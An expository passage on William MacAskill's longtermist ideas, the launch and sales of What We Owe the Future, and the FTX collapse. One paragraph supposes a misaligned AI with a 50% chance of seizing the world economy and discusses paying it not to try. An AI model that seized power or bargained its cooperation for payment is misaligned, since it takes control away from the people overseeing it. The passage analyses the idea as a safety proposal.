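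This makes lock-in more worrying, because people might have to settle lasting questions about power long before they have time for anything like a long reflection. MacAskill thought they could leave many problems, but not all, for aligned superintelligence to solve later. He recommended slowing the intelligence explosion. He had also lost much of his confidence that society would be cautious, and agreed with Wiblin that the world was making only token efforts to prepare.

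In an interview with Wiblin recorded on 6 February 2026, MacAskill proposed aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards something truly good, instead of a fixed utopia. He argued that philosophers' utopias soon look dystopian, and that locking in today's best guesses could make permanent any mistakes that nobody can yet see. But he also argued that fixing obvious problems one at a time might miss a threat to humanity's whole future. His model for viatopia was the US Constitutional Convention, which he described as locking in a process of deliberation rather than a particular result.

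Viatopia has much in common with the long reflection, but in discussing it MacAskill said more than before about who should hold power. Some people who worry about extinction want very few actors to control advanced AI, since each additional actor might release a pathogen or build a misaligned system. MacAskill called this "not an insane view", but he thinks that any single actor probably has the wrong values and that people who win total power tend to be worse than average.

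He would rather see a coalition of democracies build superintelligence than one country alone, because it is unlikely that all of them would become authoritarian. If five countries each had an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that all five would is about 1 in 3,000. The risks are not actually independent, since democracies often get into trouble at the same time. A coalition would partly answer Hanson's objection, although it would still be a very strong central power.

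MacAskill had also become interested in the character of AI systems, including how they would behave if someone tried to seize power. A completely obedient system would help that person. He told 80,000 Hours that he would prefer AI with some broad concern for society, though not a particular moral doctrine. Such concern could guard against human dictators but increase the risk from misaligned AI, since a system with no goals of its own may be less likely to take over. He called this "a great argument" but was not sure whether it worked, because a system trained on human writing might pick up goals anyway.

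One way he suggests to reduce that second risk is to make AI systems risk-averse and then offer them deals. Suppose a misaligned system has a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, a deal would have to offer it at least $500 trillion not to try. A risk-averse system would accept less, provided it believed that people would pay.

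## How was the book launched, and what came of it?

MacAskill wanted the launch to get journalists and other influential people talking about longtermism. When he announced the book to the EA community in spring 2022, he said that reaching the New York Times bestseller list would be "a huge win", and that pre-ordering a copy was probably the most valuable thing members could do to help. He hoped the book would do for future generations what Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* had done for animals. He most wanted to reach philanthropists, politicians, policymakers and people choosing careers. His publicity team was especially interested in young people who might switch to careers with more impact.

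MacAskill said on launch day that if he had written the book for effective altruists rather than the public, it would have had many more numbers, more about AI and more about which problems should come first. Chapters 2 to 7 are mainly for readers who think it is crazy to believe that anyone can improve the long-term future. He thought ranking the ways to improve it would have taken several more books.

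### The pre-order campaign

The campaign's page for EA members, *What We Owe The Future EA April pre order campaign*, explained why early orders mattered. Many bestseller lists count pre-orders as first-week sales, so months of orders can lift a book up the rankings at once. Pre-orders also persuade booksellers to stock more copies and promote them more prominently. MacAskill feared that shops would otherwise treat his book as "just another philosophy book" and run out. That had happened to *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI, after Elon Musk tweeted about it.

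The page also cited a 2004 study of how a place on the New York Times bestseller list affects sales. First-time authors sold 57% more, but the average gain over a book's first year was only 13 or 14%. MacAskill had already published two books, so the smaller figure was probably the better estimate for his book. The press opportunities that come with a bestseller may have mattered more to him than the extra sales.

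The team first promoted the book within the EA community. It offered eight randomly chosen buyers a video call with MacAskill, and Barnes & Noble gave 25% off until 22 April. MacAskill asked people whose social media followers were mostly outside the community to wait before posting about the book, because few people buy a book months in advance. The team planned to start promoting it to the public in mid-June, eight weeks before publication, so the San Francisco conference fell in the final weeks of that campaign.

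Abie Rohrig joined after MacAskill had finished writing and ran the publicity. The team asked EA members which influential people should receive the book, which programmes to approach and whose endorsements would help most. It also considered giving EA Global attendees bookmarks with a code they could scan to pre-order the book.

Local groups could use their funding to buy copies for members, but the team said that "organic" sales (orders of up to 20 copies from individual accounts, as opposed to giveaways) were critical before the launch. Large giveaways would come later. Even so, several university groups placed large orders in early summer for their autumn reading groups, and a couple of MacAskill's events involved buying copies for everyone who attended.

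When the book became a bestseller, the New York Times marked it with a dagger, which means some shops reported bulk orders. Rohrig explained that the early orders had persuaded the publisher to print enough copies. It had planned a print run typical of a philosophy book, and a reprint could take more than a month. He said bulk purchases made up a minority of sales, but one reader pointed out that this could mean 1% or nearly half. The reader also asked whether organisations that MacAskill worked for or helped govern had pressed student groups to buy. Rohrig's explanation is plausible given what happened to *Superintelligence*, but it doesn't show how much the bulk orders helped the book's ranking.

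### Too many advertisements?

The team also paid for advertisements on podcasts and YouTube channels. Tae, in *Call off the EAs*, described a friend who heard them on two podcasts and then saw them in three YouTube videos in a row. The friend was pleased at first to recognise MacAskill's name but ended up annoyed. Tae compared this with the campaign of Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who had run for Congress in Oregon that spring. Flynn's supporters bought so many advertisements that voters began to suspect cryptocurrency interests were behind him.

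Rohrig replied that avoiding this was a key priority. The team had kept its target audience broad so that the same people would not see the ads repeatedly, and it could still adjust the ads. Another reader explained that this was difficult because podcasters and YouTubers record sponsored messages as part of an episode, so an advertiser can't limit how many one person hears. Anyone who follows several creators with the same sponsor will hear them all.

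That probably made the problem worst among people who already liked the sort of programme that discusses effective altruism. Some may have been too committed to mind, as one reader suggested, but Tae's friend already worried that effective altruists worked "sinisterly hard" to win converts to longtermism, and the advertisements added to that worry. Another participant had heard published authors grumble privately about how well funded the launch was. Free coverage seems to have caused less irritation, and one person in the discussion said an NPR interview had been an effective introduction to the movement.

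### Sales and publicity

*New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2022) ranked the book number 7 on its debut, based on sales for the week ending 20 August. The book fell to number 10 the following week.

Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2022) gives sales figures from the sales tracker BookScan. In the week ending 27 August, the book ranked 18th with 2,597 copies sold, bringing its total for the year to 14,013. BookScan must therefore have counted 11,416 copies before that week, presumably almost all of them pre-orders and sales from the first few days. Yet the book was not in Publishers Weekly's top 25 for the launch week, when 11,416 copies would have put it second. BookScan may have added some sales late, but no explanation has been found.

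These figures cover only the American hardcover. The British edition came out on 1 September, and the retailer Booktopia calls it a Sunday Times bestseller without giving its position on the list. By launch day MacAskill had Swedish, Dutch and Korean translations on the way and was discussing a German one. Readers offered to help translate the book, but he said the usual difficulty was finding a reputable publisher.

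The book received remarkable publicity for a work of moral philosophy. In *Media*, MacAskill lists a New Yorker profile by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, a TIME cover story by Naina Bajekal, and August podcast interviews with Ezra Klein, Tim Ferriss, Tyler Cowen and Ali Abdaal. By 17 August, the day after the book was published, one enthusiast had counted ten podcast appearances and eleven articles.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made fun of the publicity in a review that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released a week after the book came out. An academic had once told him that a book is "an excuse to have a public relations campaign". By that standard, Alexander wrote, MacAskill was the greatest English writer since Shakespeare. He attributed the coverage to a well-funded and well-organised movement that had decided to make longtermism famous.

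Alexander was right about the purpose of the launch, since MacAskill had told the EA community that he wanted to use it to promote longtermism. But the book was more than a pretext, because MacAskill said he had put about three and a half times as much work into it as into *Doing Good Better*, and that his team had contributed even more than he had.

It is much harder to tell whether the book changed what people did. One reader wrote on launch day that, since hearing about it in May, they had shifted their reading and giving towards long-term causes. They had set aside $111,100 for the Against Malaria Foundation and estimated that about 25 people would die if they moved the money. Another reader was surprised that the book recommended having children and called this a big update.

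These are individual reports from people already on an effective altruism forum. Before the launch, a local group organiser wondered whether the campaign was meant to change public opinion, win powerful allies or inspire new careers, and whether groups should prepare for five times as many newcomers. Those questions cannot be answered from sales and magazine covers. To show that the book changed careers, researchers would have to follow readers over time and compare them with similar people who had not read it.

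### Could MacAskill speak only for himself?

On launch day MacAskill invited questions from the EA community. One reader asked whether the team had a plan for hostile publicity. He replied that some criticism, such as Setiya's review, deserved an answer, but that it was often best not to engage with clear misrepresentation. The reader asked who it would be clear to, and said that ignoring it would be too convenient if only effective altruists could see the misrepresentation. Émile Torres, a persistent critic of longtermism, had just attacked it in Salon, and the reader thought that MacAskill or another prominent longtermist should reply there.

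The reader had the stronger argument in this exchange. MacAskill had good reason not to spend his time answering every attack, but a big publicity campaign creates many readers who know longtermism only from Salon, and they could not tell whether he was ignoring a distortion or had no answer.

Someone else worried that discussing engineered pandemics in a popular book might give dangerous people ideas. MacAskill said the team had consulted experts extensively and had included only what was already in public discussion.

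He was less sure how to answer when asked whether he represented longtermism or only himself. As an academic, he disliked the idea of representing effective altruism, and he did not want to encourage the belief that the movement had a single view. But he knew that many people would treat his opinions as the movement's, and he expected the magazine profiles and the launch's success to make this more common. "Honestly, I don't know," he wrote, and asked for advice. In the meantime, he was deciding case by case how to balance saying what he thought with representing the movement.

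### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022, less than three months after publication, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors, and MacAskill advised his grant-making programme, the Future Fund. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had used customers' deposits to prop up his trading firm, Alameda Research. More than a million people lost money, and dozens of projects could not use grants they had received or been promised. From then on, it was almost impossible to separate the book's effect on public opinion from the scandal's.

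MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) argued that effective altruists should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means, and pointed readers to relevant passages in *What We Owe the Future* and *The Precipice*. Ord had warned in *The Precipice* that "a single person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause".

MacAskill then said little publicly about FTX for more than a year. His lawyers advised him against speaking about it. The law firm Mintz was also investigating on behalf of Effective Ventures, the charity whose board he sat on, and feared that his statements would influence other witnesses.

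Ord discussed it sooner, when he opened EA Global: Bay Area in February 2023. He remembered the spring and summer of 2022 as a time of "massive acceleration". Bankman-Fried had roughly doubled the money committed to the movement, and there were plans to spend it faster. Ord found it hard to tell whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. With more money available, it was harder for people to trust that their colleagues were not there for it. He also worried that a single donor's political spending could tie effective altruism to one party, and that the most famous person in cryptocurrency had become the most famous person in the movement. Ord had been watching for problems with this rapid rise, and the collapse that followed surprised him.

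Ord suspected that Bankman-Fried was a naive utilitarian. Utilitarianism judges actions by how much wellbeing they produce. A naive utilitarian tries to calculate the consequences of every choice and breaks ordinary moral rules whenever doing so seems to produce more wellbeing. Utilitarian philosophers have warned against this for two centuries, because people calculate badly and are biased in their own favour. These philosophers recommend making decisions in whatever way leads to good results, which usually means keeping promises and telling the truth.

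He wanted effective altruists to pay more attention to character, which he pictured as multiplying a person's impact by a number from −5 to +5. On that model, someone with a badly flawed character does more harm the more ambitious their plans are. Some people objected that encouraging good character does not prevent fraud, and that the movement needed to discuss how its organisations were governed. Ord agreed that character was not the only thing to improve, or even the most important.

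MacAskill eventually gave his own account in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), which accompanied podcast interviews with Sam Harris and Spencer Greenberg. He pointed out that FTX had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer. MacAskill thought that knowing about these gaps in governance would have helped more than collecting opinions of Bankman-Fried, because people who commit white-collar crimes often have good reputations beforehand. For example, everyone he had heard from described Nishad Singh, another of the executives involved, as kind and honest.

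He also discussed his own mistakes. He had introduced Bankman-Fried to effective altruism and had publicly praised him for being vegan, driving a Corolla and planning to give away 99% of his wealth. He described a "crazy halo effect" around Bankman-Fried, and he now hated having helped improve Bankman-Fried's reputation.

In 2018 several people left Alameda and warned MacAskill that Bankman-Fried was reckless and a bad manager. They expected the firm to fail, so when it prospered he assumed that they had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Some of those critics later accepted Future Fund grants or traded on FTX, which reassured him. One forum reader replied that this was worthless as evidence, because staying on good terms with FTX gave people access to its money. That seems right, at least for the critics who took grants.

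In November 2021, one person in the discussion had put the risk of FTX customers losing money at 10% a year, but they expected the cause to be hacking or bad investments, not fraud, and they halved the estimate in March 2022. That month, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave only a 1.3% chance that FTX would default on any customer funds during the year.

The collapse also made it much harder for MacAskill to speak only for himself. He was the movement's best-known advocate, a board member of one of its main charities and an adviser to the Future Fund. His board and advisory roles severely limited what he could say just when people expected him to defend effective altruism and explain what had happened. He wished he had left the board as early as 2017 or 2018, and planned to stay off boards for a while. He wrote that he was not the movement's leader and that it should not have one,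 although he had come to think that the Centre for Effective Altruism should take charge of managing it.

MacAskill told Harris that FTX had not made him reconsider the principles of effective altruism, according to a listener's summary in AnonymousTurtle's *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF & EA* (2024). That is reasonable for the book's arguments, because the fraud is not evidence about whether future people matter, how many there could be or whether anyone can help them. Giving priority to future generations also does not permit anyone to steal for them. By Ord's account, Bankman-Fried was a committed utilitarian before he heard of effective altruism.

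Professional investors also misjudged the donor, and the case for preventing extinction does not depend on forecasting what a particular person or company will do. The misjudgment is therefore a weak reason to dismiss what the people he funded say about the next million years.

The scandal raises doubts about the movement that promoted the book. One critic in the 2024 discussion argued that effective altruists had supplied FTX with staff, money, good publicity, and a way of thinking that helped motivate the fraud. If that is even partly right, anyone planning another campaign for longtermism should consider how people might misuse the idea that their actions have enormous stakes.
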